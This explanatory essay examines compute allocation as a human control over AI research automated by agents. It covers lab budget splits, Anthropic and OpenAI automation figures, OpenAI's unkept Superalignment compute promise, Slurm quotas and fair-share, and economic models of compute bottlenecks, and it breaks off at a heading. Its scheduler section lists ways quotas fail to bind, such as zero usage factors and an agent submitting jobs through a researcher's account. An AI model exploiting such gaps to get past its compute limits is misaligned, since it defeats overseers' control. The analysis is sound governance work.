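# Compute Allocation as a Human Control over Automated AI Research

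## What it means to control AI research through compute

Compute is the work that AI chips do. Companies measure it in arithmetic operations or in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day come to 24,000 GPU-hours. Because chips differ in speed, anyone adding up different types must first convert them to a common type. Training an AI model takes a lot of compute, and each use of the finished model takes some more. A company that builds these models rarely has enough chips for everything its staff want to do, so someone has to decide how many chips each team gets and for how long, which is called compute allocation.

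Compute allocation matters for more than budgeting because AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. *When AI Builds AI* reports on an expert workshop held in July 2025 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It uses "AI R&D" for the science and engineering that make AI systems more capable, and "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that speeds up this work. Work that makes models more capable is also commonly called capabilities research. Laboratories also need chips for safety research, which does little to make models more capable.

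The case for controlling AI research rests on what might happen if its automation goes far. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, the better systems go straight back into research, and advances that would have taken years arrive within months. It would need no new chips. They think it is possible and worth preparing for, though far from certain. They fear that capabilities would outrun society's ability to adapt, that people would lose oversight of the systems doing the research, and that whoever held the best systems could escape the checks that rivals, courts and other states now provide. Anyone who wants to slow or steer this process needs an input that people can withhold, and chips look easier to withhold than ideas.

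### Once round the research loop

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a simplified account of how a model is made. A company builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a very large amount of data, and then applies further techniques to draw out what the model can do. One of these is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. AI research is largely a search for better ways to do each step.

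Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make the next model better at mathematics. A person can come up with this idea without using any chips. Testing it means writing code to assemble the data, train a model on it and score the result. In 2026 the researcher may well hand that job to a research agent, an AI system that plans, codes, runs and interprets experiments over many steps. The agent works by producing tokens (fragments of text about as long as a short word), and each token takes chip time.

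The agent starts by training two small models, one on the old mix and one on the new, and comparing their scores. A better score for the new mix is only suggestive because, as Chan and colleagues point out, small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. So one or more larger experiments follow, each using many times as much compute as the first. Someone has to choose which ideas get these larger experiments, because there aren't enough chips to run them for every idea.

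Ideas that survive go into the final training run, which can last three months or more. Senior staff decide when to start it, whether to stop it and whether to release the resulting model. The company then offers the new model to customers and uses it to run its own researchers' agents. When the cycle repeats, these agents may handle the next idea slightly better than the old ones did.

Research uses chips at every stage except when a person is thinking, while human decisions cluster at a few points. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company choose the research goals, pick which ideas and findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI sorts its research into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate), using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field. The "decide"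 phase includes choosing where to allocate resources. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of the tokens that OpenAI's coding agents produced between January and August 2026. This is consistent with people keeping control of the decisions, but token counts are a poor measure of influence because a recommendation to double one team's chips fits in a single sentence.

### Four uses for the same chips

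A laboratory's compute goes to four ends.

- Final training: the long run that produces the model the company means to use or sell, including the reinforcement learning at the end.
- Experiments: all the smaller runs that test ideas, most of which never reach a product. This is experiment compute.
- Internal inference: running the company's own models for its own work. Inference means using a finished model to produce output, and research agents live on it.
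- Serving customers: the same operation as internal inference, for people outside who pay.

These labels describe what compute is used for. The hardware may be identical, and a company can often move a chip from serving a customer's request to running an agent's code within the day. An outsider who sees a busy data centre therefore learns little about which of the four uses is under way. Even the company's own accounting requires judgement, since a large experiment that goes well can become part of a product.

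Internal inference is the most recent of the four to become a serious research cost. Laboratories used to add research labour by hiring, which took months and depended on who was willing to come. If agents can do the work, a laboratory can expand its workforce by allocating more chips to them. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match experts at AI R&D, at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands. The agents would compete for chips with their own experiments, so a manager dividing up the chips would set both the number of researchers and the compute each one has for experiments.

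### How far the automation had gone by late 2026

Much of AI research is programming, which is why AI agents began doing it so early. The Hyperdimensional essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes the work as tuning complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building interfaces, and argues that much of it reduces to software engineering. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the AI-written share of approved code at Anthropic rose from the low single digits in percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

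In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which covers more of the research loop than coding. The index rates tasks on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, fully autonomous operation. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform.

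Nothing Anthropic measured had reached AL5. A system at that level would identify a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Deciding what work to do is the step closest to allocating compute, and by Anthropic's account Claude was not yet doing it alone.

The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is large enough that the method matters. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes how the figures were produced. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation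 level. Anthropic was therefore measuring itself, using its own product both to investigate the tasks and to rate them. The trend may well be real, but if the rating model applies a loose definition of "leading", it will do so across the whole index. Two honest raters could also disagree about whether a task belongs in AL3 (close direction) or AL4 (mere supervision). The index doesn't count chip-hours either, so the tasks that Claude leads could use a large part of the company's compute or very little.

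Anthropic has said that it will publish these measurements regularly and bring in outside evaluators to monitor key ones. On 17 October, EconoTimes's *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still cited the September figure. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a different Anthropic study, released the day before, in which the combined working hours of Anthropic's agents passed those of its human staff in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as those employees. The Russian-language report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) notes that these hours are time spent computing and using tools, and that Anthropic has not shown how much of that time was useful work. The hours also cover the whole company, including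 its lawyers and salespeople.

OpenAI reported on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, about what an employer might pay an engineer.

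These figures are again self-reported, and OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary. In the six months to July, more than half of the intern's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention.

### The claim, and three questions about it

This leads to the argument that whoever allocates the chips holds the strongest control people still have over AI research. For most of the history of AI, a laboratory could move only as fast as its people could think of ideas and write code. Agents now do much of the coding and some of the thinking, at any hour and in any number the available chips can run, so these tasks no longer limit research to human speed. But chips are scarce, each one has an owner, and anyone with access can count them.

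Compute is scarce, although Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the growth in the world's AI computing capacity since the beginning of 2022 at a factor of 1,000. In spring 2026, Anthropic was so short of compute that its services failed often, and it accidentally made its coding agent worse at least three times while trying to free up capacity. Epoch AI, in *Our latest work*, estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. New factories and data centres take years to build, so a company's supply of chips is roughly fixed over the months in which a software feedback loop might run.

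The part about human speed is less well supported. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic found human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code. Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer, according to Business Today. In late 2026, a laboratory could therefore have slowed its research by withdrawing reviewers as well as by switching off chips. The claim is better read as a forecast. OpenAI makes a cautious version of it, calling compute "another gating factor" that may grow more important as other bottlenecks diminish.

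Even as a forecast, it depends on three things, the most basic being whether progress slows when a company withholds compute. If researchers can learn what they need from smaller experiments, or get more out of each chip, a tight allocation might barely slow them. The early evidence is hard to interpret. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026 as agents spread, but OpenAI notes that its stock of compute had also grown significantly, so it is unclear whether agents or compute caused the increase. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute as a bottleneck mixed. The answer depends largely on whether experiments have to grow as final training runs do, and nobody outside the companies has the data to settle that.

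A person could approve every compute quota and still be following the advice of AI agents. A quota is the most compute that a person, team or agent may use at once or over a period. Scheduling software already works within quotas to determine which jobs run on a cluster, when, and on how many chips. With 30,000 agents running, nobody can approve each request by hand, so human control depends on who sets the quotas and what they know when they set them. Managers rely on experimental results to judge which line of work should get more chips, and the agents that run and interpret the experiments also write up those results.

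Even a company that allocates its chips wisely governs only itself, so the question remains whether anyone can enforce a limit across companies. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who leads, The Next Web reports. The same objection applies if only one company accepts a research compute cap, a limit on the compute it may use for capabilities research. Chips also move between companies. According to Second Thoughts, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could not make use of its Colossus 1 data centre and was handing it to Anthropic. Epoch AI observed in May 2026 that the frontier laboratories did not yet use most of the world's AI compute, so a rule that bound only those laboratories would not cover most of it.

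## How a laboratory divides its compute among experiments and agents

Compute reaches an experiment in three steps. Executives split the company's computing power between products and research. Research managers then divide the research share among teams, and a scheduler starts and stops individual jobs within those limits. OpenAI's managers have worked with quarterly budgets, while one common scheduler recalculates its queue every five minutes.

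### Products against research

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a conference in 2026 that the world would not have enough compute to satisfy all the demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. He estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 million people were using AI agents, compared with about a billion ChatGPT users. If he is right about the shortage, any chip that OpenAI keeps for research could have served a paying customer instead.

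Executives also choose between whole lines of models. In a 2026 interview transcribed by Versolexis, Brockman described OpenAI's Sora video models as a different branch of technology from its GPT models and said pursuing both for applications was very hard. OpenAI continued the Sora research for robotics. When executives narrow a programme like this, they can free more chips at once than any team leader could.

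The best public figures on the split, Epoch AI's estimates of how OpenAI spent its compute budget, are now old. They cover 2024, when OpenAI rented almost all of its chips from cloud providers.

| Use of compute at OpenAI, 2024 | Approximate spending |
|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion |
| Experiments, unreleased models and other research and development | $4.5 billion |
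| Inference | $1.8 billion |

The total is based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year were projections. Those reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings the full research cost to $2 billion. It combined training and research because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two.

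The figure for final runs is Epoch AI's own estimate, and much of it comes from one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per chip-hour, the training cost comes to about $350 million. The breakdown has no separate line for internal inference.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, using the documents they published when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. These estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies. The percentages also measure money, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final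 runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation performed. Even so, a control that covered only final training runs would have missed about nine-tenths of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024.

Later figures are less detailed. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected research and development compute at about $9 billion for 2025, and reported that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 total of around $17 billion, with research taking a little over half, compared with nearly three-quarters in 2024. The estimates come from different projections and may not be comparable, so the fall may not be real. If it is, serving customers took a growing share of OpenAI's compute even as its research budget nearly doubled. These figures don't show how OpenAI meant to divide the $50 billion.

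### Dividing the research budget among teams

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI reassessed its teams' compute budgets every quarter. Researchers who needed more for a new project between budget meetings could request "flex" compute, meaning GPU capacity beyond their budget. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told at least one team that its flex requests had been denied, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Senior executives therefore decided individual requests for extra compute, at least when the requests were contentious.

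Comparable accounts of Anthropic and Google DeepMind are hard to find. Anthropic tried to free up capacity in spring 2026, but it isn't clear from this who made the decision or where the spare chips were meant to go. Google has almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, according to Second Thoughts, but it also runs Search, Gmail and a cloud business, and DeepMind's managers can only divide the capacity Google leaves them.

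It is also unclear how well managers do this job. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Some of their views on allocation conflicted. One view was that companies had already put great effort into setting priorities and had highly optimised their use of GPUs, especially for large experiments. But one researcher thought better organisation could bring large gains, because parts of a company may do work of questionable value and executives may be an information bottleneck. The same researcher guessed, however, that most progress came from exceptional experiments that companies were running anyway.

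If that guess is right, a modest cut in research compute would mostly remove unimportant experiments, and managers would have to cut deeply to slow progress much. Five people from the interviewers' own professional networks are not enough evidence to tell whether it is, and they spoke before agents did much of the work.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team was led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left.

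Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. They said it got much less through the ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely refused its flex requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. His sources were anonymous, and former employees had risked losing their shares if they criticised the company, so outsiders could not check their accounts against records. But Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and five of the sources supported him.

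The wording of the promise makes it hard to say exactly when OpenAI broke it. According to one source, OpenAI never told the team whether it would receive 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% for three years and then most of the compute in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little compute in the first ten months and still been on schedule. OpenAI then disbanded the team with more than three years of the promised period left.

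The words "secured to date" also tied the promise to the compute that OpenAI had in July 2023. If a company's compute triples every year, a fifth of the original amount is less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. A commitment to a fixed quantity of compute therefore becomes a much smaller share of the total as the company grows, even if the company keeps it in full.

Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, and the sources described him as the only person on the team with enough political capital to win it compute. One source, however, said the problems had been there from the start. In either case, the published percentage seems to have affected the team's compute less than who argued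 for the team in budget meetings.

The team still published experiments in December 2023 in which a less powerful AI model successfully controlled a more powerful one, but one source said that lack of compute blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. This is evidence that allocation works as a control, since executives could hold back a line of research, unfortunately safety research in this case, without forbidding it.

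### What a scheduler can limit

Once a team has its budget, software schedules its individual jobs. Slurm is a widely used scheduler, and its developer, SchedMD, publishes its rules in full. A frontier laboratory may use a different scheduler, but any scheduler for a shared cluster needs roughly similar controls.

| Control | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Quota on chips in use at once | Combined scale of a group's experiments | How many experiments the group runs one after another |
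| Quota on chip-hours over a period | Total experiment compute | Whether the group uses it for one large run or hundreds of small ones |
| Limit on the number of jobs | Experiments running at the same time | Several experiments packed into one job |
| Limit on job size | Scale of one experiment | A large search split into many small jobs |
| Limit on run time | Length of one run | A run that saves its state and continues as a new job |
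| Priority, including fair-share | How soon an experiment starts | Total use, when chips would otherwise sit idle |
| Preemption | Speed of less urgent work | Whether the urgent job deserves its rank |
| Token budget | Number of agents and how long they work | Chip-hours used by the experiments that agents start |

Token budgets work differently from the other controls because Slurm's limits apply to jobs, while the model behind an agent usually runs on a server that stays on and handles requests from many agents at once. Slurm can record that server as a single long job, whether ten agents are using it or ten thousand. A company that wants to limit each agent therefore has to count tokens at the server. OpenAI already measures inference per researcher, but measuring use does not cap it. A company also needs a chip quota alongside the token budget, because an agent can use very few tokens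 to write the code for an experiment that uses a lot of compute.

Priority determines the order in which waiting jobs start. In SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, a job's priority is a sum of factors, weighted by administrators, that mostly range from 0 to 1. They include how long the job has waited, how large it is and how much compute its owner has recently used. Users can lower the priority of their own jobs but need special privileges to raise it, so an agent with an ordinary account can't simply move its jobs up the queue.

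### Two teams and a pool of agents

The factor for recent use is called fair-share. SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* gives the simplified formula as

F = 2^(−U/S/d)

where S is the share of the cluster that managers have promised to a group, U is the share of recent use that the group accounts for, and d is a setting that is normally 1. If a group has used exactly what managers promised it, U equals S and F is 0.5. A group that has used less gets a higher F, and its jobs start sooner.

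Suppose two human teams and a pool of agents share 1,000 chips, and that every chip has been busy for the past several weeks.

| Group | Promised share (S) | Average chips in use | Share of recent use (U) | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 0.40 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Team B | 0.30 | 150 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Agents | 0.30 | 550 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

For the agents, U/S is 0.55/0.30, or about 1.83, and 2 to the power of −1.83 is about 0.28. Team B's jobs therefore go first, then Team A's, then the agents'. One of SchedMD's sample configurations gives fair-share a weight of 10,000 and waiting time a weight of 1,000. Team B's jobs would get about 7,070 points from fair-share and the agents' jobs about 2,810. An agent's job that had waited two weeks would gain only another 1,000 points, so it would still rank far below an otherwise similar new job from Team B.

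The agents are last in the queue but are using 550 chips, nearly twice the 300 that managers promised them. The formula is working as intended. SchedMD explains that under fair-share, groups that have overused their share are never cut off and can still run jobs when the machine would otherwise go idle. The two human teams were entitled to 700 chips but used 450, because people sleep, go to meetings and take time to think about results. A pool of agents can have another experiment ready at any hour. With fair-share alone, the agents' compute depends on how much the humans leave unused, and the agents' approved 30% share matters only when the queue is full.

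The effect of past overuse also fades fairly quickly, because Slurm by default halves the weight of past use every seven days. Suppose the agents stop for a week while the two teams fill the whole cluster in proportion to their shares, with 571 chips for Team A and 429 for Team B. The agents' U falls from 0.55 to 0.275 and their F rises to 0.53. That is above Team A's 0.47 and Team B's 0.51, so the agents move to the front of the queue.

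Slurm has used a different method by default since version 19.05. *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm*, by Cox and Morrison, defines a group's score as its promised share divided by its share of use, or S/U. The scores are 2.0 for Team B, 1.33 for Team A and 0.55 for the agents, which is the same order as before. The scheduler ranks whole groups before it ranks the users inside them, so every member of Team B comes ahead of every member of Team A, and both teams come ahead of every agent. Adding a thousand agents to the pool would not move any agent ahead of a human. But an agent that submits jobs through the account of a researcher in Team B gets Team B's rank, and the chips it uses count toward Team B's use.

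### How firmly the limits hold

To keep the agents at 300 chips, an administrator has to set a quota on chips in use. New jobs from the pool would then wait until its running jobs released chips. In the example, this leaves 250 chips idle whenever the human teams need only 450. A company short of compute will find that hard to tolerate, and a manager under pressure to deliver results has a reason to raise the quota.

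A lower quota can also take time to reduce a group's compute use. When an administrator lowers a limit, jobs that are already running continue and the new limit applies only to later ones, according to SchedMD's *Resource Limits*. Deleting a group's entry from the database immediately cancels all its running and waiting jobs. An executive who wanted to stop a pool of agents today would need something like deletion, because a lower quota might take days to take full effect if the agents were running long jobs.

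A quota on chip-hours can be stricter. Once a group reaches it, Slurm kills the group's running jobs and starts no more. Administrators can instead have Slurm start a job only if the remaining quota is enough for it to finish. However, the recorded total normally decays with the same half-life as fair-share. If a group uses 300 chips continuously and the half-life is seven days, its recorded total levels off at about 3,030 chip-days (300 × 7 / 0.693), so a group with a limit slightly above that could run 300 chips indefinitely. To cap total use over a month, an administrator has to turn the decay off and reset the count on a fixed date.

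SchedMD describes several other ways in which a limit can fail to bind:

- Slurm doesn't enforce these limits until an administrator switches enforcement on.
- If a limit covers one type of chip, a user can get round it by requesting chips without naming a type. Administrators can close this gap with a small script.
- A class of jobs can have a "usage factor", which multiplies the time that Slurm charges for. With a factor of zero, the jobs run on real chips and add nothing to the group's recorded hours.
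- A looser rule can override a stricter one. In SchedMD's example, a user with a personal limit of 4 running jobs may run 20, because a rule for that part of the cluster takes precedence.

These features are ordinary and have legitimate uses, but because of them an executive can learn little from a quota in a policy document until someone has checked the configuration.

Preemption is the quickest of the controls. SchedMD's *Preemption* gives an example in which five small jobs occupy five machines and a user submits a more urgent job that needs three. Slurm suspends three of the small jobs, runs the urgent one for 30 seconds and then resumes the others. Administrators can instead have Slurm cancel the interrupted jobs or put them back in the queue, and can protect every job for a minimum time after it starts. Preemption is off by default. If it is turned on, a company can put its final training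 run in the top tier, where it can displace experiments. A low fair-share score won't delay the run because Slurm considers tiers first. Preemption changes which research gets done without reducing the total, because the chips go straight to another job.

### What the job is for

All of these controls depend on the same records. Slurm attaches its limits to a cluster, an account, a user and sometimes a particular part of the cluster. It also tracks how many chips each job uses and for how long. A manager can't learn from these records why someone is running a job. Suppose Team B trains a small model on a new mix of data, using 100 chips for six hours. The record shows 600 chip-hours for Team B whether the aim was to make the model better at mathematics or less likely to deceive its users.

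A laboratory can create separate accounts for separate kinds of work, but the totals are accurate only if whoever submits each job, who may be an agent, charges it to the right account. Classifying jobs by purpose is harder, and any cap on capabilities research would require it. OpenAI would also have needed to do this to prove that it was keeping the 20% promise. It could easily have added up the chip-hours charged to the Superalignment team, but any alignment work done elsewhere in the company would have appeared under other teams' names.

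## How much research progress depends on compute in economic models

A manager who halves a team's quota can work out how many chip-hours the team has lost, but not how much slower its research will go. The team might drop its least useful experiments and carry on almost as before, or half its ideas might now wait untested. Economists approach this kind of question with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Most of the argument about compute and AI research uses one with two inputs:

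F = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

K is experiment compute, and L is cognitive labour, meaning the thinking, planning and coding that people and research agents do. F is research effort, the amount of useful research the two inputs produce together. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour.

The number r determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution instead, which is 1/(1 − r). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is the percentage by which a company would increase its compute per worker to produce the same research at the lowest cost. The formula assumes this percentage is the same for every mix of inputs, so economists call it a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function.

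If r is positive, compute and labour are substitutes. Researchers who are short of chips can think harder, design better experiments and run fewer of them. If r is negative, the two are complements, and each is of limited use without the other. At r = 0 the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a), the Cobb-Douglas function.

A negative r puts a ceiling on what labour can achieve. As L grows, L^r shrinks towards zero (a million to the power of −0.2 is only 0.06), so the formula approaches [aK^r]^(1/r), which equals a^(1/r) × K. If both inputs are measured in units of what a company has today, K, L and F all start at 1. With a = 0.5 and r = −0.2, the ceiling is then 0.5^(−5), or 32 times the starting pace. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) uses this example and rounds the ceiling to about 30. Research approaches the ceiling slowly,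 since a hundred times as much labour raises F to 6 and a million times as much raises it to about 24.

### Halving the compute for experiments

The same formula gives the effect of cutting compute on research effort. Suppose agents have raised a laboratory's cognitive labour, L, from 1 to 100 while its experiment compute, K, has stayed at 1. With r = −0.2, L^r is 0.398, and F is (0.5 + 0.199)^(−5), or 5.99. If managers then halve K, K^r rises to 1.149 and research effort F falls by 40%, to (0.574 + 0.199)^(−5), or 3.61.

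With r = +0.2, the hundredfold increase in labour gives F = (0.5 + 1.256)^5, or 16.7. Halving K lowers F by only 17%, to (0.435 + 1.256)^5, or 13.8. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| r | Elasticity of substitution | Fall in F with today's labour | With 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 30% | 40% | 45% |
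| 0 | 1 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| +0.2 | 1.25 | 28% | 17% | 9% |

With today's labour, halving experiment compute reduces research effort by about 30% in every row, so r hardly matters. The weight a matters more. With a = 0.7 and r = 0, the reduction is 38%. The value of r becomes important only as labour grows. Each agent a company adds makes its experiment compute a stronger control over research if r is negative, and a weaker one if r is positive. Anyone who predicts that compute will become the main control over AI research because agents are multiplying is therefore assuming that r is negative, at least for experiments.

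### When the labour also runs on chips

So far the labour has come free of compute, which is roughly right for people and wrong for agents. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write cognitive labour as

L = H + A × K_inf / c

where H is human labour, K_inf is the compute that runs the agents, A is the quality of the algorithms and c is the compute that one agent needs. If agents do practically all the work, H is negligible and L is proportional to K_inf.

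Halving a laboratory's total compute then halves both K and L. The one half factors out, so F falls by exactly half whatever r is. Managers can't avoid this by dividing the remaining chips differently, because the best split of half the chips yields half as much effort as the best split of all of them. F falls by less when people do some of the cognitive labour. If a laboratory starts from K = L = 1 and people do half of that labour, halving all the chips cuts F by about 39%, with r at either −0.2 or +0.2.

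This makes the effect of a limit on total research compute much easier to predict than the effect of a limit on experiments alone. In a laboratory where agents do nearly everything, halving chip quotas for experiments but leaving token budgets alone could reduce research effort by anywhere from a few percent to half, while halving both would reduce it by half.

### From research effort to the rate of progress

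Research effort isn't yet progress. Whitfill and Wu connect the two with

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how earlier progress affects later progress. If φ is below 1, a given percentage improvement gets harder to find as algorithms get better, and if φ is above 1, it gets easier. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls the exponent λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter" because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. If λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

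Duplication also makes a cut slow progress less. With λ = 0.5, halving F slows progress by 29% instead of 50%. The 40% loss in the earlier example becomes 22%, and the 17% loss becomes 9%. The ceiling of 32 falls to between 5 and 6. Davidson treats F as the pace of progress, which means setting λ to 1. At that value, a year's worth of research takes about 20 months after a 40% loss.

Nobody has a reliable value of λ for a workforce of agents. A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that limits on parallel work could delay runaway progress even after AI has automated R&D. If so, adding agents speeds up research less than proportionally, and taking chips away from them also slows it less than proportionally.

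### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from what companies had bought. Between 2014 and 2024, the price of compute fell sharply relative to researchers' pay. If compute and labour are substitutes, companies should have responded by raising their ratio of compute to staff by a larger percentage than the relative price changed, and if they are complements, by a smaller percentage.

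Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year. They assumed that AI did none of the cognitive labour in this period. They then used a regression to estimate how the compute-to-staff ratio varied with relative prices, allowing for fixed differences between companies.

This first version gave an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which corresponds to an r of about +0.61. On that estimate, compute and labour are strong substitutes. In the example with a hundred times the labour, halving experiment compute would reduce research effort by only about 3%.

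Raw compute may be the wrong input, though. As the largest models grow, a company may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu's second version therefore replaces K with the number of experiments near the frontier:

E = x × (research compute) / (training compute)

The factor x accounts for extrapolation from small experiments to full scale. If tests at a thousandth of full scale reliably predict full-scale results, a company can run a thousand times as many useful tests, and x is 1,000. This version gave an elasticity of substitution between experiments and labour of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements, so once labour is plentiful, halving the number of frontier experiments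 would halve research effort.

So the same 27 observations support a loss of 3% or 50%, depending on whether compute is measured in units of computation or in frontier-sized experiments. Computation got cheaper, but frontier-sized experiments got more expensive because training runs grew faster than prices fell. Staff costs fell as a share of spending under both measures. That falling share suggests staff and compute are substitutes if compute got cheaper, and complements if it got more expensive.

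In the second version, E is a ratio, so a company that halved the compute for both its experiments and its final training runs could run as many frontier experiments as before, each half the size. A rule that limited only final training runs would raise E, and the company might find better algorithms faster than without the rule. In this model, a cap slows the search for algorithms only if it cuts experiments by more than it cuts training, or if it cuts the number of agents.

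### How much weight the estimates can bear

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge weaknesses in their data. Their staff counts come from PitchBook, a business database, and don't separate researchers from other employees. They had wages from financial statements only for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and filled in the rest from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They also guessed which chips each company used each year.

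The figures for research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu took a press report's 1 to 3 ratio of OpenAI's research spending to its training spending in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year. According to Epoch AI's later breakdown, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other R&D as on final training runs that year. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but that is hard to believe over a decade in which these companies changed so much. Fixing the ratio also keeps the number of frontier experiments constant in the data, so the second regression estimates how companies trade experiments against labour without any variation in experiments. Whitfill and Wu say that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

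The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar across several checks, which is a little generous. Changing how the price of compute was calculated lowered the first version's elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, just on the complements side of 1. That means an r of about −0.12, which would put the ceiling at a little over 300 times the starting pace. In the second version, the estimates stayed close to zero or below it in every check. One argument for the second version is that if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate much, but it changed it completely.

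*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. They would like laboratories to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then measure what the teams produce. That would be expensive, so they suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead of human labour. A survey would be cheaper still. It would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

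The survey could detect strong complements but probably not the sign of r. Starting from K = L = 1, doubling one input raises F by 40% if r is −0.2 and by 43% if r is +0.2, and no manager can estimate output precisely enough to tell these apart. An experiment that gave some teams a hundred times as much AI labour would show a much larger difference, with F rising to 6 if r is −0.2 and to nearly 17 if r is +0.2. Laboratories with tens of thousands of agents could presumably run such an experiment now.

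### Epoch AI and Davidson on the ceiling

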